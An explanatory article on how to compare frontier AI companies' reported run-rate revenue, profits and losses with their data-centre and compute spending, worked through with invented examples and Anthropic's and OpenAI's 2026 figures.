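# Revenue, profit and debt at frontier AI companies: how to compare reported run-rate revenue with data-centre spending

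## Who earns the money and who pays for the data centres

Frontier AI companies train the most capable AI models and sell access to them. Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) do little else. Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, build competing models inside much larger businesses. All of them need data centres, which house accelerators (chips designed for AI calculations) and the power and cooling equipment that keeps them running. The industry calls the computing capacity of these buildings "compute".

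An AI company's revenue is hard to compare with the cost of the data centres it uses, partly because the two are usually reported in different units. Companies tend to announce run-rate revenue, which is the sales of a recent month or so scaled up to a year, while the price of a data centre covers many years of use. The AI company also often doesn't own the data centre. Another firm bought the chips, perhaps with borrowed money, and the AI company pays to use them. Reported revenue and spending can therefore concern different companies and different years, even when they involve the same chips.

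Revenue is what a company earns from its customers in a period, cost is the value of what it uses up in that period, and profit is revenue minus cost. Capital expenditure (capex) is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings and chips. Debt is borrowed money that the company must repay with interest. A lease is a contract to use someone else's property for a set time at a set price.

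### One dollar, from the customer to the lender

Suppose a law firm pays one dollar to have an AI model summarise a contract. It buys through the online marketplace of a cloud company (a firm that rents out computers over the internet), which keeps 10 cents as commission. These amounts are invented, since real contracts vary and are mostly private. The dollar is a cost to the law firm, 90 cents of it is revenue to the model's developer, and 10 cents is revenue to the cloud company.

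AI developers often sell through marketplaces run by cloud companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its share prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). When a customer pays a dollar and the marketplace keeps 10 cents, some developers book the whole dollar as revenue and the commission as a cost, while others book only the remaining 90 cents. The choice doesn't affect profit, but it changes reported revenue by a fair amount.

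The developer needs compute to answer the law firm's request. Suppose it pays the same cloud company 50 cents for that compute, so the cloud company has now collected 60 of the original 100 cents. The 50 cents are a cost to the developer and revenue to the cloud company. The developer has 40 cents left to pay for its staff, its advertising and the training of its next model, which takes a great deal more compute.

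Of the cloud company's 60 cents, perhaps 10 go on electricity and staff. Another 30 cover wear on the chips and the building, but the company doesn't pay that money to anyone this year. The chip maker was paid when it delivered the chips, possibly years earlier, and booked the full price as revenue then. The cloud company treated the purchase as capex and spreads the price over the years it expects to use the chips. Each year's share is called depreciation.

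The cloud company pays for the chips before it earns money from them, and it often borrows to cover the gap. If it borrowed, maybe 5 of its 60 cents go to interest, which is a cost to the cloud company and revenue to the lender. The 15 cents left after all its costs are the cloud company's profit. It must also repay the loan principal, which takes cash but counts as neither cost nor revenue, because the lender is only getting its own money back.

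The law firm spent one dollar, but revenue along this chain adds up to $1.55, with 90 cents at the developer, 60 at the cloud company and 5 at the lender, not counting the chip maker. When total "AI revenue" across many companies grows, part of the growth can come from counting the same money at more companies.

OpenAI's real figures are much more lopsided than the invented ones. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, by the newsletter writer Zitron, describes audited accounts showing that the company had revenue of $13.07bn in 2025 and expenses of $17.2bn to its supplier Microsoft. That is about $1.32 to Microsoft for every dollar of revenue. About $10.6bn of the Microsoft expenses fell under research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly model training, and about $6bn under cost of revenue, which covers serving customers. OpenAI's total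 costs were $34bn, or $2.60 per dollar of revenue.

So customers did not pay for all that compute. Investors covered most of the difference (some of the $34bn will have been pay in shares, which uses no cash). Investors have since put in much more. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI closed a $122bn funding round earlier in 2026, the largest private raise on record.

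The order of payment also determines who could lose money. If customers and investors stop paying the developer, the developer may stop paying the cloud company, which then has to repay its lender from other funds. The chip maker has already been paid, but it could lose whatever it has invested in its own customers.

### The same purchase in three statements

Accountants describe a company with three statements. The income statement covers a period, usually a quarter or a year, and subtracts costs from revenue to get a profit or loss. The cash flow statement covers the same period and records the money coming in and going out. The balance sheet lists what the company owns (its assets) and what it owes (its liabilities) on one date. The difference belongs to the owners and is called equity.

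Take an invented company, Larch, that transcribes recordings with an AI model. Its owners put in $20,000. On 1 January it signs a three-year lease on a room at $30,000 a year, and buys a machine for $120,000 that it expects to use for four years. It borrows the whole price of the machine at 10% interest and agrees to repay $40,000 at the end of each year. Over the year it sells $150,000 of transcription and spends $60,000 on wages and electricity. Leaving tax aside, the first year looks like this, in thousands of dollars:

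| Event | Income statement | Cash flow statement | Balance sheet on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +150 | +150 | |
| Wages and electricity | −60 | −60 | |
| Lease on the room | −30 rent | −30 rent | 52 asset, 52 liability |
| Machine | −30 depreciation | −120 purchase | 90 asset |
| Loan | −12 interest | +120 borrowed, −40 repaid, −12 interest | 80 liability |
| Result | profit of 18 | cash up by 8, to 28 | equity of 38 |

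Larch paid 120 for the machine in January, but only 30 counts as a cost this year because Larch expects to use it for three more years. The other 90 is on the balance sheet as an asset. Larch also owes 60 in rent for the two years left on its lease, but the balance sheet shows a liability of 52 because US accounting rules discount later payments at an interest rate (10% here). Larch doesn't own the room, but it owns the right to use it, so the same 52 also appears among its assets.

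On the evening of 1 January, before Larch has a single customer, its income statement is blank and its bank balance is unchanged, because it spent the whole loan on the machine. Only the balance sheet has changed, and it now shows a loan of 120 and a lease of about 75, against 20 of the owners' money. If the room were not ready until the following year, the lease would not be on the balance sheet either, and a reader would have to look for it in the notes to the accounts. A promise to rent an unbuilt data centre works the same way, which is one reason a company can have enormous compute commitments and a modest balance sheet.

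Rent, interest and loan repayments also don't fall when sales fall. If Larch's sales were 100 instead of 150, it would lose 32 and end the year 22 short of the cash it needs.

In a real company, profit and cash flow can differ by much more. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3bn, a net loss of $80.7bn, and $3.9bn of cash coming in from its operations. Most of the net loss, $72.4bn according to Nolan, came from convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can swap for shares. The notes became more valuable as Anthropic did, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss even though no money leaves the company. Anthropic's operating loss, which excludes this and other financial items, was $693m.

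The $693m operating loss also includes costs that used no cash. Without pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.6bn, so those two items account for roughly $2.3bn. The remaining difference between the operating loss and the $3.9bn of operating cash flow is presumably depreciation and timing, such as customers paying in advance and bills not yet settled. Anthropic's day-to-day business brought in cash over the six months, although the headline loss could be misread as $80bn of cash spent.

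### Developers that rent and developers that own

Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute. Almost all of Anthropic's spending goes to three suppliers, the largest of which is Amazon, according to a research note from the investment firm InterCapital (weaker evidence than a filing). Anthropic rents from SpaceX's xAI division, a direct competitor, under a contract that either side can end with 90 days' notice, according to the financial data company PitchBook (2026). PitchBook estimates that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3bn to $5bn.

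OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described his own company in much the same way at a Fortune conference on 8 December 2026. He said that it rents, buys and builds compute, and that "we resell it at a positive margin" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public*). He presumably meant that customers pay more than the cost of the compute used to serve them. He can't have meant the margin after all costs, because OpenAI lost $10.9bn on revenue of about $10bn in the third quarter of 2026, even on an adjusted measure that leaves some costs out.

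A company that rents compute reports it mainly as an expense in its income statement, where it can be compared with the revenue it helps to earn. Google and Meta own most of their data centres, as does xAI within SpaceX. Their compute spending appears first as capex, then as an asset that is depreciated over several years, and these figures are mixed with the capex and depreciation of the rest of the group.

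AI revenue is harder still to pick out. When Google's search engine puts an AI-written answer on a results page, the money comes from the advertisements on the page, not from the answer. Meta uses AI models to choose which advertisements people see, and its money also comes from the advertisements. When Google's researchers train a model in Google's own data centres, one part of the group is supplying another, so the group's accounts record no revenue.

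Accounting rules require listed companies to report their results by segment, but the segments follow the way managers run the business, and AI is seldom one of them. Google's cloud segment will include the rent that AI developers pay, any commission on sales of Claude, and ordinary data storage for companies that don't use AI. SpaceX earns money from AI when it rents compute to Anthropic, but that money isn't evidence of demand for xAI's own models. Some companies publish a figure for "AI revenue", but they choose their own definition. Outsiders can therefore see fairly well what the companies that own the data centres spend, but can hardly see their AI revenue, which is why most attempts to compare the two use Anthropic and OpenAI.

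### How far to trust the figures

The best evidence comes from the accounts of listed cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google's parent Alphabet. US law requires these companies to publish accounts every quarter, an outside auditor checks the annual ones, and executives who knowingly certify false figures can go to prison. The accounts are very reliable evidence of capex and debt, but the companies rarely report AI separately.

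Anthropic joined this group only recently. On 1 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially sent a draft S-1, the prospectus a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator (Anthropic, 2026). The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. The shares were offered at $83 and began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), the sale raised $81.3bn, the most in any initial public offering (IPO) and more than the $75bn SpaceX raised in June.

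Figures in a filing have not necessarily been checked in every detail. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not passed judgement on the document's accuracy. Auditors examined Anthropic's annual figures, which cover years when the company was much smaller, but not the interim ones, which matter most at a company growing this fast. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times that of the first half of 2025, and revenue in the third quarter alone was $16.96bn, more than in the entire first half.

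There is no public filing for OpenAI, and the best figures come from its audited 2025 accounts, which were leaked. Zitron is a harsh critic of the company, but the Financial Times verified the documents independently, and its totals of about $19bn for research and development and close to $6bn for sales and marketing match Zitron's. The individual cost lines also add up to the $34bn total. Outsiders lack the explanation that normally accompanies such numbers. In the 2024 accounts, $3.74bn of losses went to "noncontrolling members capital", and Zitron wrote that it was unclear what this meant. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI’s balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, found it "hard to know what to think" of the leak as a whole.

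OpenAI's quarterly figures are less certain. The company presented its third-quarter results to investors on 10 November 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* relied on one person familiar with the matter. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* that Bloomberg cited several unnamed people and the Wall Street Journal saw documents. All three outlets were probably reporting the same presentation, so their agreement is good evidence of what OpenAI told investors but adds little evidence that the figures would survive an audit. The figures are consistent with each other, since the reported margin of −109% on revenue of $10bn gives the reported adjusted loss of $10.9bn. Dina also repeats a warning about comparing OpenAI's revenue with Anthropic's, because Anthropic includes sales through its cloud partners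 while OpenAI counts only its share of some of them.

A listing would settle much of this. OpenAI said on 8 June 2026 that it had submitted its own confidential S-1, and that it was announcing this because it expected the news to leak (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, called 2026 an ill-advised time to list. On 4 November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). A month later he told staff in a memo that revenue was now the company's "north star", with sales further in the future counting for less. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) links this change to the planned listing. On 8 December Brockman again called 2027 the most likely year, without giving a date.

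US rules let a company keep its S-1 confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anthropic's S-1 became public 24 days before its first day of trading, so OpenAI might not publish its full accounts until a few weeks before its own shares start trading.

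## How to turn a run-rate figure into revenue

Until OpenAI publishes its accounts, outsiders will learn about its sales mostly from run rates, and Anthropic still quotes one beside its published accounts. A run rate, also called annualised revenue, is in its simplest version a company's latest month of revenue multiplied by twelve. Recognised revenue is what a company books under accounting rules for a period that has ended. The two are nearly equal if sales hardly change from month to month, but Anthropic's sales change a great deal. It put its run rate at about $81bn at the end of October 2026, while the revenue it recognised over the four quarters to the end of September adds up to about $35bn.

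Readers should find out which period the company multiplied to get its run rate and which sales it counted, then compare the run rate with recognised revenue for the nearest quarter.

### Signed subscriptions and metered usage

Software companies that sell yearly contracts often report annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of the subscriptions their customers have signed. Suppose Larch, the invented transcription company, has signed 50 offices for a year at $100 a month each. Its ARR is $60,000, and the offices owe that money even if they record nothing.

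Other customers pay Larch by the hour of recording, and over the last 28 days they paid $10,000. A year has about 13 periods of 28 days, so Larch can report a usage run rate of $130,000, or a total of $190,000 with the $60,000 of ARR. But nobody owes Larch the $130,000. If usage halves in January, the total falls to $125,000 within four weeks, while the ARR stays at $60,000 until the contracts come up for renewal.

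AI developers charge for much of their service by usage. A business connects its software to the model and pays for the amount of text the model processes. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, but Anthropic must still pay for the compute it has reserved.

People use the two terms loosely. In *Scoop*, an Axios report, Mills (2026) called the same OpenAI figure both "annual recurring revenue" and an "annualized revenue run rate". Most companies multiply recent revenue, but some multiply recent bookings, which are signed contracts that the company may not yet have delivered, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The label is therefore not much help, so a reader has to look for the definition.

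Anthropic's prospectus defines its run-rate revenue as usage fees from the last 28 days multiplied by 13, plus monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12 (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*). A 28-day window always contains four of each weekday, so an extra weekend can't distort the figure. Multiplying a 31-day month by 12 would give a year of 372 days. The subscription part resembles annual recurring revenue (ARR), but monthly subscribers can cancel next month, so multiplying by 12 assumes they will stay for a year.

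Anthropic warns that its run-rate figure does not replace revenue under US accounting rules, is not a forecast, and has not been independently verified. It also says that holidays can make the figure swing, and that the figure can include fees from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage policies. Those customers presumably won't stay for long. Anthropic expects growth in the run rate to slow, possibly sharply.

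### The arithmetic of steady growth

If a company's revenue grows by the same percentage every month, the run rate is enough to work out the past year's revenue. Call the latest month's revenue M and the monthly growth rate g. The run rate is 12M. Revenue one month earlier was M/(1+g), which is Mq if q stands for 1/(1+g), and revenue two months earlier was Mq². The twelve months together come to M(1 + q + q² + … + q¹¹), which equals M(1 − q¹²)/(1 − q). Dividing by 12M gives

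last year's revenue ÷ run rate = (1/12) × (1 − q¹²)/(1 − q)

At 10% growth a month, q is 0.909 and q¹² is 0.319, so the ratio is (1/12) × 0.681/0.0909, or 62%. The same method gives the next twelve months' revenue if growth continues at the same pace:

| Monthly growth | Last 12 months' revenue, as a share of the run rate | Next 12 months' revenue, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
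| 5% | 78% | 139% |
| 10% | 62% | 196% |
| 20% | 44% | 396% |

A run rate overstates what a growing company earned last year and understates what it will earn next year if it keeps growing. The figures in the last column get very large at high growth rates, which hardly any company sustains for a year, so I would treat them as upper limits.

To estimate g, take the twelfth root of the ratio between two run rates a year apart and subtract one. Anthropic's run rate grew from $1bn at the end of 2024 to $9bn at the end of 2025, according to InterCapital, or about 20% a month. The formula then gives 2025 revenue of 44% of $9bn, or $4.0bn. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the accounts show $4.6bn. OpenAI's run rate grew from $6bn in 2024 to $20bn at the start of 2026, according to *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion*, a Reuters story published by KSL. That is about 10.6%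 a month, for which the formula gives $12.2bn, compared with $13.07bn in OpenAI's leaked accounts.

Both estimates are too low, by 13% and 7%. Anthropic's is too low because its growth slowed during 2025. Its revenue roughly doubled between the first and second quarters, then grew by about 75% in the third and about 50% in the fourth. When growth is fastest early in the year, sales reach a high level sooner than the formula assumes, so the year's total is higher. A company whose growth sped up during the year would have less revenue than the formula suggests.

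Companies sometimes annualise growth as well as revenue. InterCapital quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, telling CNBC that the business grew "80-fold" in the first quarter of 2026. Recognised revenue little more than doubled from the quarter before, so Amodei was presumably annualising the quarter's growth. A run rate that triples in one quarter, from $9bn to $27bn, would grow 81-fold in a year if it tripled every quarter, and InterCapital puts Anthropic's run rate at $30bn early in the second quarter.

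### Anthropic's run rates against its accounts

Anthropic's accounts are now detailed enough to check the run rates it announced before it had to publish accounts. Only revenue for the fourth quarter of 2025 is missing, and a reader can get it by subtraction. Revenue for all of 2025 was about $4.6bn. It was $376m in the first quarter, $787m in the second (Morningstar, *How Anthropic makes money*) and $1,382m in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). That leaves about $2.0bn for the fourth.

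| Period | Recognised revenue | Times four | Run rate at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | about $2.0bn | about $8bn | $9bn (end of December) |
| Q1 2026 | $4.73bn | $18.9bn | $14bn (February) |
| Q2 2026 | $11.56bn | $46.2bn | $47bn (May) |
| Q3 2026 | $16.96bn | $67.8bn | over $65bn (July), about $71bn (30 September) |
| October 2026 | not yet published | | $81bn |

The last four full quarters add up to $35.3bn. The $81bn run rate is about 2.3 times that.

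The May figure is the most useful check because May is the middle month of its quarter, so its sales should be close to the quarter's monthly average if growth is fairly smooth. Fortune (2026) reported that the run rate hit $47bn in May, which implies $11.75bn over three months. Anthropic recognised $11.56bn for the quarter, less than 2% below that. Its run rates have therefore been a fair description of its sales when it stated them, though $47bn was still about five times its revenue over the four quarters to the end of March.

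The run rates also show that growth was uneven, which the quarterly totals don't. Third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue, but most of the increase came early. The run rate had already passed $65bn in July and was only about $71bn on 30 September, by Ehsan's calculation. It then rose by roughly 14% in October alone.

The flat late summer may be due to customers using less during the holidays. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions such claims but gives more weight to users' dislike of some of Anthropic's models and to strong competition from OpenAI. If the holidays are the reason, part of October's jump came from people returning to work, and the jump is weak evidence about later months. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic lost business to a rival and won some of it back, and it could lose or gain business this way again.

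Revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2bn. If October's pace held through December, the fourth quarter would add about $20bn, bringing 2026 revenue to around $53bn. If the run rate reached $100bn by the end of the year, as Reuters' sources expected, 2026 revenue would still be only about $56bn.

### A $100 sale through a cloud reseller

Suppose a bank buys $100 of Claude usage through a cloud company. According to a Reuters analysis, Anthropic pays its cloud partners about 16% of the revenue it earns through them, so the partner gets about $16. Anthropic books the sale gross, as $100 of revenue and an expense of about $16. A developer that booked it net would show about $84 of revenue.

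Counting revenue as gross or net changes any percentage that has revenue as its denominator. If the compute to serve the bank costs $50, the developer keeps $34 either way, which is 34% of gross revenue and 40% of net revenue.

US accounting rules base the choice on control. A company that controls the service until the customer receives it books the full price, and a company that only arranges for someone else to supply it books its fee. Two developers with different contracts can therefore follow the rules and report very different revenue from the same $100. Suppose the cloud company runs the model on its own machines, sells it under its own name and pays the developer a fifth of the price (an invented share). The developer books $20 but doesn't pay for compute, so the $20 may be worth nearly as much to it as the $34 in the example above.

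*Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter based on company filings, confirms that Anthropic reports revenue gross, before subtracting partners' fees. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through partners, so these fees come to about 8% of the total. Subtracting them would lower third-quarter revenue from $17.0bn to about $15.6bn.

OpenAI leaves out sales through partners such as Amazon's and Google's cloud businesses, according to Reuters. That makes a much bigger difference than the fees do. If about half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue also came through partners, its direct sales were around $8.5bn, compared with OpenAI's $10bn. Anthropic was 70% ahead in reported revenue but perhaps 15% behind in direct sales. Both comparisons are valid, but a reader who wants to know how much customers spend on each company's models needs totals that include partner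 sales, and OpenAI hasn't published one.

### OpenAI's $70bn and its $50bn

Outsiders may briefly have seen such a count without knowing it. On 29 September 2026 Mills reported, citing people familiar with the finances, that OpenAI's run rate had grown by more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was almost $70bn. On 8 October the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had told investors its annualised revenue for September was almost $50bn. OpenAI had itself indicated the higher figure to investors at a separate event. The Irish Times carried the story as *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026).

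A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the gap came mainly from an attempt to produce a figure directly comparable with Anthropic's. According to this person, the $70bn included sales through cloud partners and the $50bn did not.

The partners' fees alone can't explain a $20bn gap. At 16%, OpenAI would need to sell $125bn a year through partners, far more than its entire business. Partner sales can explain the gap only if the $50bn leaves out most of their price. They would need to be $20bn a year if OpenAI counted none of that price, or $25bn if it counted a fifth. Either would be about a third of the wider total, a plausible share given that Anthropic's is half.

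OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10bn, which investors learned in November, allows a second check. A $70bn run rate means $5.8bn of sales in September, which leaves $4.2bn for July and August together, or $2.1bn a month. OpenAI averaged $2.2bn a month in the second quarter, and everyone agrees that sales were rising fast, so the $70bn can't have been on the same basis as the recognised revenue. A $50bn run rate means $4.2bn in September and an average of $2.9bn in July and August, which fits a quarter of rapid growth.

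The $50bn is therefore the figure to compare with OpenAI's accounts. Four times the quarter's revenue is $40bn, which is lower only because September was the best month of the three. The $70bn may still be a reasonable estimate of what customers spend on OpenAI's models. By that measure, OpenAI was level with Anthropic at the end of September, but nobody has published how OpenAI calculated the $70bn.

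The day after the Financial Times story, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a run rate of $70bn by the end of the year (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’*). If that target used the narrower count, OpenAI will almost certainly miss it. The run rate was still about $50bn at the end of November, and the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). Reaching $70bn would take 40% growth in December.

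Quarterly revenue could still look healthy. If sales stay flat at September's level through December, fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5bn, 25% more than in the third quarter, but that growth will have happened in August and September.

### Whether the customers stay

A run rate assumes that this month's customers will spend as much in each of the next eleven months. The usual measure of whether customers keep spending is net revenue retention, which is what a company's customers from a year ago pay now, divided by what they paid then. Rijo notes that Anthropic reported about 900% at the end of September. Established software companies generally consider 120% good.

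Net revenue retention doesn't show how many customers left. If ten customers paid a total of $100 last year, six have left, and the other four now pay $900 in total, net revenue retention is 900%. It also covers a year in which many businesses first began using AI models heavily, and those businesses can't repeat that initial increase.

Anthropic also publishes some customer counts. More than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous twelve months, up from about 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 of them were above $1m, and about 250 were above $10m. Counting each customer at the highest threshold it passed gives a minimum of about $5bn out of the $35bn. The total must be a lot higher, because about 85% of revenue comes from businesses, according to InterCapital. But you can't tell from these counts whether the largest 20 customers bring in 5% of revenue or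 40%.

US rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that accounts for 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name it. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from OpenAI's leaked accounts that Microsoft and SoftBank, both investors in the company, together paid it $1.17bn in 2025, about 9% of its revenue. An investor may keep buying for reasons an ordinary customer wouldn't have, or stop for reasons unrelated to the product.

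Anthropic's revenue is also concentrated in recent models. Those released in the six months to the end of September earned more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Anthropic therefore has to replace most of what it sells about twice a year, whereas an accounting software company can earn money from the same product for a decade. Each time, customers can compare Anthropic's new model with a rival's. A programmer can often move metered work to another developer with modest effort, so the 900% is less reassuring than it would be for accounting software.

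### When to use the run rate and when to distrust it

When a company is growing quickly, its run rate is a better guide to the near future than last year's revenue. In May 2026, Anthropic had a run rate of $47bn and had recognised roughly $9bn in revenue over its last four full quarters. Its 2026 revenue will probably be above $53bn, so the run rate was the closer estimate, though still too low.

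A run rate is a worse guide to annual revenue when the month behind it was unusual. For example, a homework-help service that earns $10m in each of the nine months of the school year and $2m in each summer month has annual revenue of $96m. Its run rate would be $120m based on October and $24m based on July. With an older company, a reader could compare this October with last October, but Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year hides any seasonal pattern.

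Trial offers cause a similar error. If 200 offices each pay Larch $50 for a trial month, the run rate rises by $120,000. If 150 of them then cancel and the other 50 stay at the same price, Larch collects $37,500 from them all over the year. A run rate from the month before a price cut also overstates revenue, because it uses the old price.

It is harder to tell whether a run-rate figure includes free credits, which developers and cloud companies often give new customers. Under accounting rules, usage that nobody pays for isn't revenue, but a company that annualised usage at list prices would include it in its run-rate. Anthropic's definition refers to fees, which should keep free usage out. OpenAI hasn't published a definition, so readers can't know whether its figure includes free usage.

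The right revenue figure also depends on the year of the spending. The right comparison for a 2026 data-centre bill is 2026 revenue, which for Anthropic is about $53bn, not October's $81bn run rate. For 2027, the run rate is only a starting point. Starting from the third quarter's annual pace of $67.8bn, Cape Fear Advisors estimated the following year's revenue at about $82bn if growth keeps slowing as it did that quarter, and at $193bn or more using any of the growth rates it measured from the filing. If revenue stayed at October's run rate, the total would be $81bn, almost the same as the lower estimate. Anthropic has to sign its compute contracts before it knows which estimate is closer.

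## How to tell whether the company makes a profit

For the three months to the end of September 2026, Anthropic reported an adjusted operating profit of $2.5bn, an operating loss of $567m and a net loss of $23.3bn. All three figures are correct, but they differ in which costs they include.

The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, such as compute, salaries and marketing. The net result also includes interest, tax and changes in the value of financial instruments. The adjusted operating result leaves out some operating costs that the company chooses. Anthropic leaves out pay in shares and non-cash charitable contributions, according to *Anthropic*, a profile by the investment research firm Sacra.

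| 2026, $bn | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.86 | 18.81 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating result | about −0.6 | +2.2 | +2.5 | about +4.2 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about −12% | 19% | 15% | about 13% |
| Net result | −14.4 | −66.3 | −23.3 | −104.0 |

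Several first-quarter figures are half-year totals minus second-quarter figures, because the filing combines the first two quarters. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives adjusted operating income of $1.62bn for the half. The second quarter alone earned more than that, so the first quarter must have made an adjusted loss. The second-quarter net loss comes from a Korean news report, *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026).

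### From revenue down to the net loss

In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.96bn and spent $9.86bn on compute and infrastructure, which left $7.1bn. Its other operating costs, including staff, marketing and cloud partners' commissions, came to about $7.7bn, so it made an operating loss of $567m.

Below the operating loss, Anthropic booked a $21.9bn charge for the rising value of convertible notes and similar instruments, and about $0.8bn for everything else. Adding these to the operating loss gives the net loss of $23.3bn. The adjusted profit is the operating loss with $2.0bn of charitable charges and roughly $1.1bn of share-based pay added back.

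The operating result is the best of the three figures to start from when comparing revenue with the cost of compute. It counts everything the company uses up in running the business and excludes the notes, which have nothing to do with selling AI. None of the three figures measures cash, and Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6bn of cash over the same nine months in which it made an operating loss.

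### Why a rising share price can cause a loss

Suppose Larch, the invented transcription company, borrows $100,000 from an investor by issuing a note. The investor may choose to take 1,000 Larch shares instead of repayment. The shares are worth $100 each when they sign, so the note is worth about $100,000.

Six months later a new backer buys Larch shares at $300. The investor could now swap the note for shares worth $300,000, so the note is worth about that much. If Larch records the note at its current value, its debt rises by $200,000, and the increase goes into the income statement as a loss. This loss doesn't change what Larch's customers pay or how much cash it has in the bank.

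The loss can also reverse. If the share price fell to $150 in the next quarter, Larch would book a gain of $150,000 because investors had become more pessimistic about the company. If the investor instead took the shares when the price was $300, the debt would disappear and $300,000 would move into equity, without anyone ever paying the $200,000.

The existing owners gave up value by letting the investor have $300,000 of shares for $100,000. But they would have given up the same amount by selling the investor 1,000 ordinary shares at the start, and the income statement would then have shown no loss.

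Anthropic's valuation rose from $380bn in its February 2026 funding round to $965bn in the round it announced on 28 May, according to Sacra. The net loss rose accordingly, from $14.4bn in the first quarter to $66.3bn in the second. The half-year loss of $80.7bn included $72.4bn from the notes and, as Parekh found in the filing, $8.8bn from the same kind of accounting applied to agreements to buy notes. Adding the operating loss of $0.7bn gives $81.9bn. Other income, presumably interest on the company's cash, reduced the total by about $1.1bn.

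Mowshowitz dismisses the $80bn, arguing that the notes were effectively shares already. That seems right for judging the business, and it applies to earlier periods too. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reports that Anthropic's net loss for 2025 was $42bn, of which $34bn was an accounting charge.

OpenAI's 2025 net loss was also much larger than its operating loss, at $60.4bn against $20.9bn. Cape Fear Advisors attributes the gap of roughly $40bn to revaluing similar instruments. Judged by operating results, Anthropic was in better shape than OpenAI, but comparing only net losses would suggest the opposite, because Anthropic lost $80.7bn in six months and OpenAI lost $60.4bn in twelve.

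### Why Anthropic slipped back into loss

Williams (2026), who read the whole prospectus, notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026. The profit lasted only one quarter because operating costs then rose by $6.9bn, from $10.6bn to $17.5bn, while revenue rose by $5.4bn, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Compute accounted for $4.3bn of the increase in costs.

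Anthropic names two main causes in the amended filing, which Rijo quotes. It spent $5.0bn on compute under short-term commitments and booked $2.0bn of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations.

Anthropic normally reserves compute 12 to 18 months before it needs it, according to *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026). Customers wanted more than it had reserved, so it rented the rest at short notice and paid more. *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (Makhana Mornings, 2026) describes this as a scheduling problem, in which customers arrive before the cheaper capacity does. Compute spending rose from 48% of revenue to 58% in one quarter.

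Most of the $5.0bn that Deutscher calls a "charge" was ordinary rent that Anthropic would have paid under any kind of contract, not a one-off expense. Only the extra price of short-term capacity is unusual, and Anthropic hasn't published it, saying only that short-term compute "currently costs significantly more". If short-term capacity cost 13% more than long-term capacity, the same machines would have cost $4.43bn under long contracts, and the operating loss would vanish. If it cost 50% more, they would have cost $3.33bn, and Anthropic would have made an operating profit of $1.1bn. "Significantly more" probably means more than 13%, so with better timing Anthropic would likely have made a small profit, even after the donations.

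Lower prices also reduce profit. Anthropic estimates that price reductions on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600m between the second and third quarters. Had customers bought the same amount at the old prices, revenue would have grown by 52% instead of 47%, and the extra $600m would have just cancelled the operating loss. But customers would probably have bought less at those prices, and newer models may be cheaper to run, so the cuts reduced profit by less than $600m.

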